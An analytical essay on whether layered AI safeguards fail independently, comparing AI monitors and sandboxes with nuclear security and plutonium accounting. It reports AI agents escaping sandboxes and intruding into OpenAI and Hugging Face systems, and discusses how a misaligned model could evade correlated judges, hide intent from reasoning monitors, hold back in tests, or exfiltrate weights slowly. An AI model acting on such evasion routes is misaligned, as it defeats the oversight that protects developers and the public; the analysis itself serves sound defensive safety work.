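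The menu has to include everything the recipient can observe. If the AI can also decline to answer a yes-or-no question, there are three outcomes and its response carries up to 1.6 bits. If it can instead choose in which second of a minute to answer yes or no, there are 120 outcomes and the cap rises to 6.9 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time removes the choice of timing. Lampson thought that restricting the form of a bill in a similar way would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

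A fixed menu of answers works for tasks like approving a payment or sorting a fault report into one of 16 categories, but not for writing software or explaining a medical result, where the operator can't list the answers beforehand. Asking more questions makes the AI more useful but also lets it send more bits. The operator can't set the cap below the amount of information the job requires. If an engineer wants the AI to pick the best of a million equally plausible designs, the answer has to carry about 20 bits, and the AI could use those 20 bits to send something else.

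Limiting how many bits an AI can send also doesn't make its answers correct. An AI can approve a faulty reactor valve with a single bit. Lampson set aside the danger that a program might not perform as advertised, which may be the larger danger when an AI can choose from only a few answers.

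## Do the layers around current AI systems fail independently?

An AI whose job can't be done by choosing from a fixed list of answers needs several imperfect layers of protection. Developers have described their layers in some detail, but researchers have only begun to measure how often the layers fail together.

### OpenAI's four layers

In November 2026, OpenAI explained how it protects its most capable models between training and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the four layers. Alignment trains the model to behave as its developers intend. Security and sandboxing (running the model in a closed-off computing environment) restrict the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones. Monitoring and response look for abnormal behaviour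 so staff can investigate and step in. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert.

The company relies on different layers at different stages.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | training and testing inside sandboxes | sandboxing, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | employees' everyday work, outside the sandbox | alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions, monitoring |
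| External deployment | use by the public and by other organisations | alignment, classifiers, investigation after the event |

No stage gets the full benefit of all four layers. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code, so the sandbox no longer confines it. Multiplying the failure probabilities of all four layers would therefore count protections that do little at a given stage.

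Alignment also differs from the other layers because those layers matter most when alignment has failed. An event tree would start with a misaligned model, and the analyst would need the probability that each remaining layer fails given such a model. That probability could be much higher than the layer's ordinary failure rate, since a misaligned model may choose outputs that are likely to get past the layer.

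Outside evaluators may soon provide some evidence on whether these layers fail independently. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

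### Safety cases without a failure probability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called this ideal "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

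The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal based on alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommended that developers repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using models from the training runs those sandboxes are meant to contain. It also recommended that they store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later stages when employees and customers use the model.

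*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. The company was therefore already using some form of safety case, although it had described the rigorous version as a distant goal.

A nuclear safety case can include an accident frequency estimated from an event tree. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead requires that the associated risks be "sufficiently minimized" before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability in a dangerous field. The company says it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage, but it does not appear to have published a probability that they all fail together. It is unclear whether any other developer has.

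Leaving the number out is better than publishing one calculated by multiplying guesses. But without some measure of how often the layers fail together, outsiders can't tell whether a fourth layer reduces the risk tenfold or hardly at all.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, has argued that AI companies lack the redundancy and rigour of nuclear plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that fully carrying out the safety-case proposal would be a huge improvement on current practice, though he did not know whether it would be enough.

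### When a second stage can't catch what the first one missed

OpenAI also uses the word "layers" for the stages of its monitoring system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, followed by a human response. The probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit, the reviewer then reads the monitored agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and the investigative agent looks more closely at whatever the reviewer flags.

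Multiplying the miss rates of the reviewer and the investigator would be wrong even if they failed independently. The investigator examines only items the reviewer has flagged, so it cannot catch the reviewer's misses. If each misses 10 percent of the harmful items it examines, together they miss 19 percent, whereas multiplying the rates gives 1 percent.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Share missed |
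|---|---|---|
| Both examine everything, and either can raise the alarm | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1% |
| The second examines only what the first flags, and must confirm it | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 19% |

The second arrangement misses more than either inspector would alone, but it is useful because it removes false alarms that would otherwise overwhelm the people who respond. Shared blind spots lower the total missed in this arrangement. If both inspectors missed exactly the same 10 percent, the total would be 10 percent instead of 19.

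OpenAI's random checks and its separate audits of internal traffic give it another chance to notice harmful activity that passes the first screening. Another stage that only re-examined existing alerts would miss that activity.

The reviewer and the investigator also both read the model's reasoning, so a model that stopped writing down its intention to cheat could weaken both stages at once. The activation probes might still detect something, since they don't depend on what the model writes.

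### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Alignment itself can combine several techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques with seven failure modes, meaning conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

Two of the techniques train a model on feedback about its answers, one with feedback from people and the other with feedback from another AI. Three more aim to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers then train those AIs to reproduce the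 combined result. The sixth technique, representation engineering, finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The seventh, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that would explain and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai focus on failure modes that could affect many different techniques. One is the "safety tax", the performance or money that a developer gives up for safety. If developers won't accept this loss, they may skip a technique however well it works. Another is a sudden or extreme jump in capabilities, which could take a model past the level at which a technique works. Debate has a more specific weakness, because it depends on truths being easier to defend than falsehoods.

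They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation between them. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the others. That may be difficult in practice, because feedback training, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering fit easily into how companies currently build models, while debate and Scientist AI would require larger changes. The techniques that are easiest to combine may therefore share more failure modes than a designer would like.

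This analysis is conceptual and can't give a joint failure rate, because a table of shared failure modes can look the same for different rates. Suppose two techniques share a failure mode and fail independently once its condition is present. If the condition arises in a fifth of cases and each technique then fails half the time, each fails in 10 percent of cases and both fail together in 5 percent. If the condition is always present but each technique fails only a tenth of the time, each still fails in 10 percent of cases, but both fail together in only 1 percent.

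Dung and Mai also cite one experimental result, from Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. A model had a hidden "backdoor" that made it misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Human feedback, further training on good answers and adversarial training together failed to remove the backdoor. This shows that several techniques can fail together, but not how often they do.

### Counting the actions that two inspectors both miss

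Inspectors are easier to measure than training techniques, because researchers can give them all the same items. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested inspectors on the same 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as a command that would delete a company's database. According to the test labels, an inspector should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about 180.

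One inspector was a layer of 174 fixed rules that each look for a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were language model judges, which read each proposed action and chose to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang hid the written descriptions of the actions from the judges because many descriptions revealed the threat.

The rule layer missed 13.4 percent of the actions it should have blocked, and two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent. The table compares the joint miss rates Yang measured with those predicted by multiplying the individual rates. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows how the second inspector did on the roughly 59 actions that the first judge missed.

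| Pair | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Second inspector's miss rate on the first judge's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge and the rule layer | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | about 12% |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | about 49% |

The rule layer did about as well on the judge's misses as on everything else. The second judge did far worse, missing almost half of them. If that share were a beta factor, it would be above the range of 0.07 to 0.4 that Littlewood cited for redundant channels.

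The result for the rule layer is imprecise because it rests on only seven joint misses. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 7 out of 560 is about 0.5 to 2.6 percent, so the data are compatible with independence but do not prove it. The figure for the two judges is nearly five times what independence predicts, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### How many layers is a pair worth?

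Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent layers. If n independent layers each missed a share g of harmful actions, their joint miss rate would be gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and taking logarithms gives

n = ln P(joint) / ln g

When the real layers have different miss rates, g is their geometric mean. For two layers, that is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two pairs in the table then give

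two judges: g = 0.105, so n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

judge and rules: g = √(0.105 × 0.134) ≈ 0.119, so n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1

An operator who uses two model judges therefore gets the protection of about 1.3 independent ones. The second judge still helps, cutting leaks from about 59 to 29. The value for the judge and the rules is slightly above 2 because they failed together a little less often than independence predicts, which may be chance.

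The measure can overrate a pair whose members differ greatly in quality. Suppose one inspector misses 50 percent of harmful actions, the other misses 10 percent, and the weaker one misses everything that the better one misses. Then 10 percent of harmful actions get past both, so the weaker inspector adds nothing. But g is about 0.22, and the formula gives 1.5 equivalent layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest value possible for each pair, which it would have if its misses overlapped completely.

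The results across all the pairs depended somewhat on how Yang counted referrals to a human. One judge, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. A referral protects the operator only if a person examines the action and rejects it.

| How Yang counted a referral | Any two judges | Rule layer and one judge |
|---|---|---|
| as a miss | 1.22–1.44 equivalent layers | 1.86–2.09 |
| as a catch | 1.21–1.57 | 1.80–2.13 |

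The gap between the two kinds of pair remained under both methods, but the choice of method reversed five of Yang's other conclusions. Some confidence intervals also overlapped, especially when a referral counted as a catch.

### Choosing the next layer

Yang also tested how much the rule layer or a fourth judge would add to a stack of three judges. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, he counted the harmful actions that the set let through and the added layer caught, then summed the four counts. The rule layer caught 86 of these leaks and the fourth judge caught 22 if referrals count as misses, or 31 and 21 if referrals count as catches.

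A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to its value. Yang added a package of cloud-computing rules to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent when referrals counted as misses, but the package caught nothing that any set of three judges had let through. A much cruder list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7 percent of harmful actions by itself, yet it caught nine leaks. The third inspector in the earlier example showed the same pattern.

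The rule layer's developers had tuned it on 300 of the actions in these tests. Another 630 came from a set they had used to find and add missing rules. The rule layer missed 52.9 percent of the dangerous actions among the remaining 189, which covered areas that the standard rules did not target. In another test, on third-party actions, every layer missed most of the cases, and the rule pairs' failures were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

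A supplier may also change the model that an operator uses as an inspector. Yang requested a particular Claude model for one of the judges, but a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded which model had answered. A company that uses a supplier's models as inspectors therefore has to check which model gave each reply to know which one it tested.

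No opponent adapted to the inspectors in Yang's test, so the 1.3 percent average may not hold against a strategic sender. Yang warns that two inspectors can score close to two equivalent layers and still give no protection against an attack aimed at what both miss. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied attackers who knew the defences and found that estimates based on testing each safeguard separately understated how much got past the full stack.

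### Why language models make the same mistakes

Three of the six pairs of judges in Yang's test combined models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a Claude model. When referrals counted as misses, all six pairs showed a statistically significant correlation. The median correlation was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.014 for a judge paired with the rule layer, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both miss exactly the same items.

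Part of this correlation may come from actions that are hard for every judge, as some inputs were for Knight and Leveson's programs. Yang tried to separate this shared difficulty from similarities in how the judges work. Shared difficulty accounted for 31.8 to 61.8 percent of the correlation, depending on how he measured difficulty, and the data could not show what caused the rest.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests a reason to expect some similarity in how the layers fail. Language models from different companies often learn from much of the same public text and code. They may also have similar safety training, and an operator may give them the same instructions and tools. Using a second judge from another company removes only some of these connections. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62 percent of the programs had security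 flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

This could be a particular problem when one AI inspects another. If training has taught a model to treat a certain flaw as normal, it may produce that flaw and also fail to notice it in another model's work. Ghanem proposes testing for this with the ratio

ρ = measured escape rate / (rate of producing flaws × rate of missing flaws)

The last rate comes from flaws planted without using the model under test. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means the inspector is especially likely to miss that model's flaws. For Yang's inspectors, the same kind of ratio is about 4.7 with the two judges and 0.9 with the judge and the rule layer. But Yang's figures concern two inspectors, and Ghanem says nobody has yet directly measured his broader claim about models that build, defend and test the same software.

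Better models may not solve the problem. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of different language models, after adjusting for chance agreement, and found that the mistakes became more correlated as the models became more capable. Each judge in a newer stack could then miss less than its predecessor, while the second judge caught a smaller share of what the first missed. The joint miss rate could still fall, but more slowly than multiplying the individual miss rates would suggest.

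In August 2026, OpenAI said it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and saw this as a way for safeguards to keep up with growing capabilities. A more capable inspector would help with outputs that no person or fixed rule can interpret. But if its blind spots resemble those of the model it inspects, it will give less protection than its average accuracy suggests.

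Ghanem thinks fixed rules, mathematical proofs and sufficiently different models can restore independence for the kinds of flaw they cover. People can help too, but someone who reads an AI's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent inspector. This is another reason to be cautious about counting a judge's referral to a human as a catch.

### The July incident

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 involved real layers and an AI that nobody had told to get past them. In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞, most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

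The sandbox clearly failed, and the other three layers seem to have contributed little. The agents' behaviour shows that alignment did not hold them back, and OpenAI says that models in research have not yet completed the safety training required for release. Blocking safeguards are used mainly at later stages. Help Net Security reported that monitoring before the incident concentrated on high-risk internal deployments and frontier training runs. It may therefore not have covered this test as it would now.

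July was therefore a poor test of whether four layers fail independently, because most of them were weak or missing. If four working layers each failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together once in 10,000 cases. If only the sandbox was working, the failure rate would be one in ten. A missing layer can thus matter more than any correction for common causes, much as the open valves in the American containment mattered more than small leaks through its seals.

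OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools. It also uses virtual machines that separate the model from the underlying computer, sandboxes, and a network boundary that cuts all the computers in the group off from the internet. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI removed shared services that might have been vulnerable. In nuclear safety analysis, a service that many supposedly separate systems use is a possible common cause of failure.

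### What monitoring added

OpenAI later replayed the recorded July activity with its expanded monitoring switched on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them if somebody had acted on the alert.

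The replay suggests that a different kind of layer can catch what a sandbox lets through. It is weaker evidence than a new incident, though, because OpenAI ran the test already knowing what had happened in July. The replay also tested the new monitors only against recorded agents, which could not react to them. Live agents that knew about the monitoring might have behaved differently.

The sandbox failed again on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. This time monitoring was in place, and it did not fail with the sandbox. It flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later.

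OpenAI stopped the run after 2.5 hours. The leak stayed open until then, even though the alert had notified people, so any estimate of how well monitoring works has to include the response time.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause. It then added blocks in two layers that it described as independent. This probably means each block can work without the other. Showing that their failures are statistically independent would require more evidence, because one mistaken assumption about what to block could affect both.

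In November, the company introduced Control Room, a central system that must approve each research job's requests before a model can produce more output. Output ends within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an instruction to stop a job. Raj reports that the service refuses all requests if it breaks down. This is a sensible defence against ordinary breakdowns, like a valve that closes when it loses power. But Control Room acts only after someone or something has decided to stop the job, so it can't make up for a monitor that raises no alarm. OpenAI has automated that decision for one important case, and now stops a research job as soon as monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

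OpenAI estimated in August that the extra monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models under observation. Yang's results suggest that money for another layer may be better spent on one that uses different evidence than on another judge reading the same text. The September incident also supports this, since monitoring tracks what the model does and does not depend on the network restrictions working.

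One incident is far too little to estimate a failure probability. Monitoring caught the September escape, so it has one success and no misses. The convention Takahashi used for containment leaks would count this as half a miss in two trials, a miss rate of 25 percent, but almost any other rate would also fit the data. The record also leaves out any escape that every monitor missed, unless someone discovered it another way, so the known cases may overstate how well monitoring works.

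If developers published which layers worked and which didn't every time a safeguard failed, researchers could begin to estimate joint failures from experience, as Idaho National Laboratory does for nuclear plants. They would still have to allow for incidents that nobody noticed, and for models changing much faster than plant equipment such as valves. ITPro reports that a California lawsuit alleges 80 incidents involving a "loss of control" at OpenAI. The company's own policy is to investigate whenever a safeguard fails, even if no harm follows, and to disclose the results where it considers this possible and appropriate.

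## How do nuclear security and safeguards deal with deliberate opponents?

Nuclear regulators also have too few sabotage incidents to estimate a failure rate. They use PRA for accidents and other methods for deliberate opponents. In the United States, a nuclear power plant has to withstand a specified attacker, and mock attackers test whether it can. Under international safeguards, inspectors look for plutonium that a state or a plant operator may be diverting to weapons, and they need tests that work even if the diverter knows how they work.

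### An attacker without a frequency

The design basis threat describes the attacker that a plant must be able to defeat, much as the design basis accident describes the accident it must survive. According to the NRC, it has been part of the agency's rules since 1979, and the agency revises it as threats change.

The current rule, in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and know which equipment to hit. They carry automatic weapons and explosives and may arrive by land or water, in one group or several, using force, stealth or deception. An insider may give them information, switch off alarms or join the attack. The plant must also be protected against vehicle bombs, a threat from its own staff and a cyber attack.

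The rule gives no frequency for attacks by such people. In an event tree, the attack would have a probability of 1, and only the plant's response would be uncertain. The rule also assumes that the attackers know a lot about the plant, so the plant's defence can't depend on their ignorance.

Security analysts then work out the plant's target sets. A target set is a minimum combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably melt the core or expose the spent fuel. Fault trees contain the same kind of combinations. Security analysts keep the list of combinations but drop the failure probabilities, because multiplying them may make the loss of two pumps look very unlikely even though attackers with explosives can destroy both. If the pumps stand side by side, destroying the second takes little extra time.

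Defenses built to a design basis threat protect a plant only against attackers who fit its description. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in the 1990s this threat was a single team of three people, helped by one insider who provided information but did not fight. It had hardly changed since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy. The NRC assumed a larger force after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the revised rule still left out attacks from the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

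Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has long criticised the NRC's security rules. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that the hijackers considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target. They rejected it partly because they wrongly thought the airspace around it was protected. They chose among targets by what they expected to get past, as a strategic sender chooses among outputs.

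### Barriers counted in minutes

A plant's guards have to detect an intrusion, assess it, reach the attackers and stop them. Fences and walls give them time to do this. A determined attacker with the right tools will eventually get through any of these barriers, so each barrier's value is the delay it causes, and these delays add up.

Suppose attackers need one minute to cross a fence, four to break through a wall and five to open an inner door, and the guards arrive six minutes after an alarm. An alarm at the fence leaves ten minutes, which is enough. An alarm at the inner door leaves five, so the guards arrive a minute too late. A second alarm on that door would not help, however reliable it was, although multiplying miss rates would make it look valuable. The plant would do better to add a second alarm at the fence or make the door take two minutes longer to open.

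### Mock attacks

The NRC tests these defences with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary force attacks a working plant. It inspects each plant every three years, normally with two exercises. According to NRC staff, inspectors spend the first week touring the site, studying its defence plan and playing through attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from US special operations troops. During a two-week break, the mock attackers rehearse, and the plant's owner can object to parts of a scenario that it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The attack takes place in the final week, with laser equipment and blank ammunition. A second team of guards stays on duty in case of a real attack.

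The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025, including one inspection at a fuel facility. The NRC canceled three other exercises, two because of weather and one because government funding lapsed.

| Result | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | the guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | the attackers disabled part of the set | 1 |
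| Ineffective | the attackers disabled the whole set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | an anomaly made the outcome unclear | 0 |

The guards lost two of 33 exercises, or 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 20 percent. This estimates how often the defence fails once an attack of this kind has begun, not how likely an attack is. Because the inspectors choose scenarios that exploit weaknesses, the figure is closer to a maximum than it would be with random scenarios. But the true rate could be higher, because two scenarios per visit may miss the worst one and the guards know an exercise is coming.

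Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, never more than two in a year. The NRC gave all eight its lowest significance rating, even though by its own definition losing a whole target set means that the core or the spent fuel would probably have been damaged.

Earlier tests went much worse. Lyman reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 (47 percent) failed to stop the mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He puts the failure rate since the exercises resumed after 2001 at about 5 to 10 percent of plants a year, in tests that assume a larger attacking force. NRC staff say the exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in written security plans.

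### Who plays the attacker?

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency will stop running these exercises once the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, and will instead observe one that the plant's owner conducts (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Until then, owners will have a larger role in writing the scenarios.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the wider changes to security inspections as a way to focus on what matters most, using about half the previous resources. Lyman objects that an owner that designs its own test has many ways to make sure the guards win. NRC staff list three protections against conflicts of interest in the current exercises: independent mock attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. None applies when the NRC observes an owner's exercise.

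The present arrangement isn't fully independent either. The nuclear industry's lobbying group manages one of the two teams of mock attackers, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both. An AI developer that writes and grades the attacks on its own safeguards has the same conflict of interest, and no regulator oversees its tests.

### A leakage limit for sabotage

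The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a separate proposal, would connect the specified attacker to a leakage budget. The current rule requires guards to prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of the spent fuel. The proposal would instead require them to prevent any release that exceeds the radiation dose limits used in licensing. It would also drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let each plant work out how many it needs.

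Owners who adopt the new objective would look for "achievable" target sets, meaning ones that the specified attackers could destroy and whose loss would irreversibly push the dose over the limit. If a plant has none, even without guards, alarms or operator actions, most of the physical security rule would no longer apply to it. A small reactor might qualify if it can't release enough radioactivity to exceed the limit, whatever anyone does to it. Its safety would then rest on a worst-case bound, so nobody would have to predict what an attacker will do.

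Lyman objects that a deliberate meltdown as severe as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident would no longer count as radiological sabotage, because the projected doses would stay within the limits. The limits would therefore permit a meltdown that many people would want a plant to prevent.

### Accounting for plutonium

Force-on-force exercises are designed for plants whose owners want to stop the attack, but under international safeguards the owner may be the opponent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System* (Buechler, 1983) counts facility operators among those who might divert material. An operator knows the building far better than a visiting inspector and can choose when, where and how to take material.

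Inspectors therefore keep accounts of the material, as an auditor does with money. European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines that term, usually shortened to MUF, as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. For one accounting period,

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, it should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure 508 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg, which may be due to theft or measurement error. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

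The inspectors have to choose how large the MUF must be before they raise an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing is missing, and the detection probability is the chance of an alarm when material really is missing. A lower threshold raises both. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 2.42 kg, and the inspectors accept false alarms 5 percent of the time. With Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value,

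alarm threshold = 1.645 × 2.42 ≈ 4.0 kg

detection probability = Φ((8 − 4.0) / 2.42) ≈ 95%

So if 8 kg disappears in one period, the inspectors will probably notice. But the diverter can take two-thirds of a kilogram in each of twelve months. If every month has an independent error of the same size, the error in the yearly total is √12 times as large:

σ of the total = √12 × 2.42 ≈ 8.4 kg

alarm threshold = 1.645 × 8.4 ≈ 13.8 kg

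detection probability = Φ((8 − 13.8) / 8.4) ≈ 25%

A year's worth of errors can easily hide a bomb's worth of plutonium. The result depends heavily on how the monthly errors combine.

| Source of the monthly errors | σ of the yearly total | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| measuring the stock, so that errors cancel | 2.42 kg | 95% |
| independent errors in receipts and shipments | 8.4 kg | 25% |
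| the same instrument bias every month | 29 kg | 9% |

Errors in measuring the stock cancel because January's closing stock is February's opening stock. If inspectors overestimate it, January's material unaccounted for (MUF) comes out too low and February's too high by the same amount. A bias that repeats every month builds up instead, as a common-cause failure would.

Measurement errors also grow with the size of the plant. Nuclear Engineering International gives uncertainties of 0.1 to 1 percent for laboratory analysis, the most precise method. For a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an overall error of 0.3 percent would be 24 kg. Inspectors would then detect the loss of 8 kg about 9 percent of the time, only slightly more often than they would raise a false alarm.

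### Choosing a test that the diverter may know

If the errors are independent, the inspectors could also test each month separately. They would have to raise the monthly threshold to about 6.4 kg to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent for the whole year.

| Test | All 8 kg taken in one month | 8 kg spread evenly over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| each month separately | 76% | 11% |
| the yearly total | 25% | 25% |

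If thefts happened at random and were usually sudden, monthly tests would be the better choice. But a diverter who knows about the monthly tests will spread the loss over time and have only an 11 percent chance of being detected. The timing of the thefts doesn't affect the chance of detection when the test uses the yearly total.

Researchers including Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir have studied such problems as inspection games, in which the inspector and the inspected party each choose a strategy with the other's options in mind. The inspector looks for the test with the highest detection probability against the diverter's best reply. In the table, the lowest figures in the two rows are 11 percent and 25 percent, so the inspector chooses the yearly total.

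The inspectors can guarantee a 25 percent chance of detection by testing the total, and no other test can guarantee more. If the diverter spreads the loss evenly, statistical theory shows that the total is the best possible test for that pattern, so the diverter can always hold the inspectors to 25 percent. This worst-case bound is rather low, but it holds even if the diverter knows which test the inspectors will use.

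Inspectors who rely on the yearly total also can't raise an alarm until the year ends, while the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. If they want both speed and good detection against the worst-case diversion strategy, they have to give up some of each or buy better measurements.

Inspection games also explain why inspectors choose items at random. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the diverter empties four of them. Inspectors who always weigh the same 50 containers will find nothing if the diverter knows which ones. If they instead pick 50 at random, they will find at least one empty container 94 percent of the time, whichever four the diverter chose.

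The diverter might respond by taking 0.2 kg from each of 40 containers. Nuclear Engineering International gives uncertainties of 1 to 10 percent for the instruments that measure a container without opening it. At 10 percent, the missing 0.2 kg is no larger than the ordinary measurement error. Inspectors therefore combine three levels of checking. They count the items to find missing ones, measure some to find large partial losses, and send a few samples to a laboratory to find small losses.

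Even a modest detection probability may deter a state. Leaving aside the cost of false alarms, a diverter who weighs gains against losses will hold back if

penalty / gain > (1 − detection probability) / detection probability

The penalty has to be more than three times the gain when the detection probability is 25 percent, but only about a nineteenth of the gain when it is 95 percent.

### What carries over to an AI

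A developer could adopt the design basis threat almost directly, by stating what it assumes an AI knows and can do, then showing that the safeguards hold against such an AI. The developer might specify that the AI has read the inspectors' code, can make 10,000 attempts and can pass notes to other copies. The developer then doesn't have to estimate how likely the AI is to misbehave.

Specifying the threat is harder when the opponent is an AI. A human team can carry only so many weapons, and military advisers know roughly what it can do. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new model, which may find methods that its developers never listed. Even for human opponents, the NRC's specification of a three-person team stayed too weak for a long time.

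OpenAI recommends that developers test a sandbox by having the models it is meant to contain attack it, much like a force-on-force exercise. This helps because the mock attacker has the same abilities as the real one. But a model, unlike human mock attackers, may hold back in a test.

Delay applies less well to AI, because it gives staff time to respond to the theft of a model's weights but not to the leak of a password.

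Material accounting can detect stolen plutonium because a thief who takes 8 kg leaves 8 kg less behind. An AI that copies a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory of files would show nothing missing. The operator instead has to compare all the data that left with the data that it can explain. This may work for model weights. Suppose the unexplained traffic varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 50 gigabytes, and a thief wants to send out one terabyte. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and independent daily errors, a test on the total gives the following results.

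| Duration of the theft | Data taken per day | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 GB | almost 100% |
| 30 days | 33 GB | 98% |
| 365 days | 2.7 GB | 28% |

Someone who steals data slowly has the same advantage as someone who diverts plutonium slowly, so a developer who checks only for sudden surges is using the wrong test. No such test would help with a short secret, because a few hundred bits would be too small to distinguish from the daily variation in outgoing data.

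Random checks also rely on the measurement working wherever the inspector looks. A scale detects an empty container anywhere in the store, but an AI's inspectors may have a blind spot like kind 10, which random checks don't remove.

IAEA inspectors can return with better instruments and measure much of the same material again. An AI operator that keeps unalterable records, as OpenAI recommends, can likewise recheck them whenever a better inspector becomes available. This can reveal a leak months later, though it can't bring the content back. A leaked password can be used immediately, whereas a late discovery of missing plutonium may still leave time to act before somebody builds a weapon.

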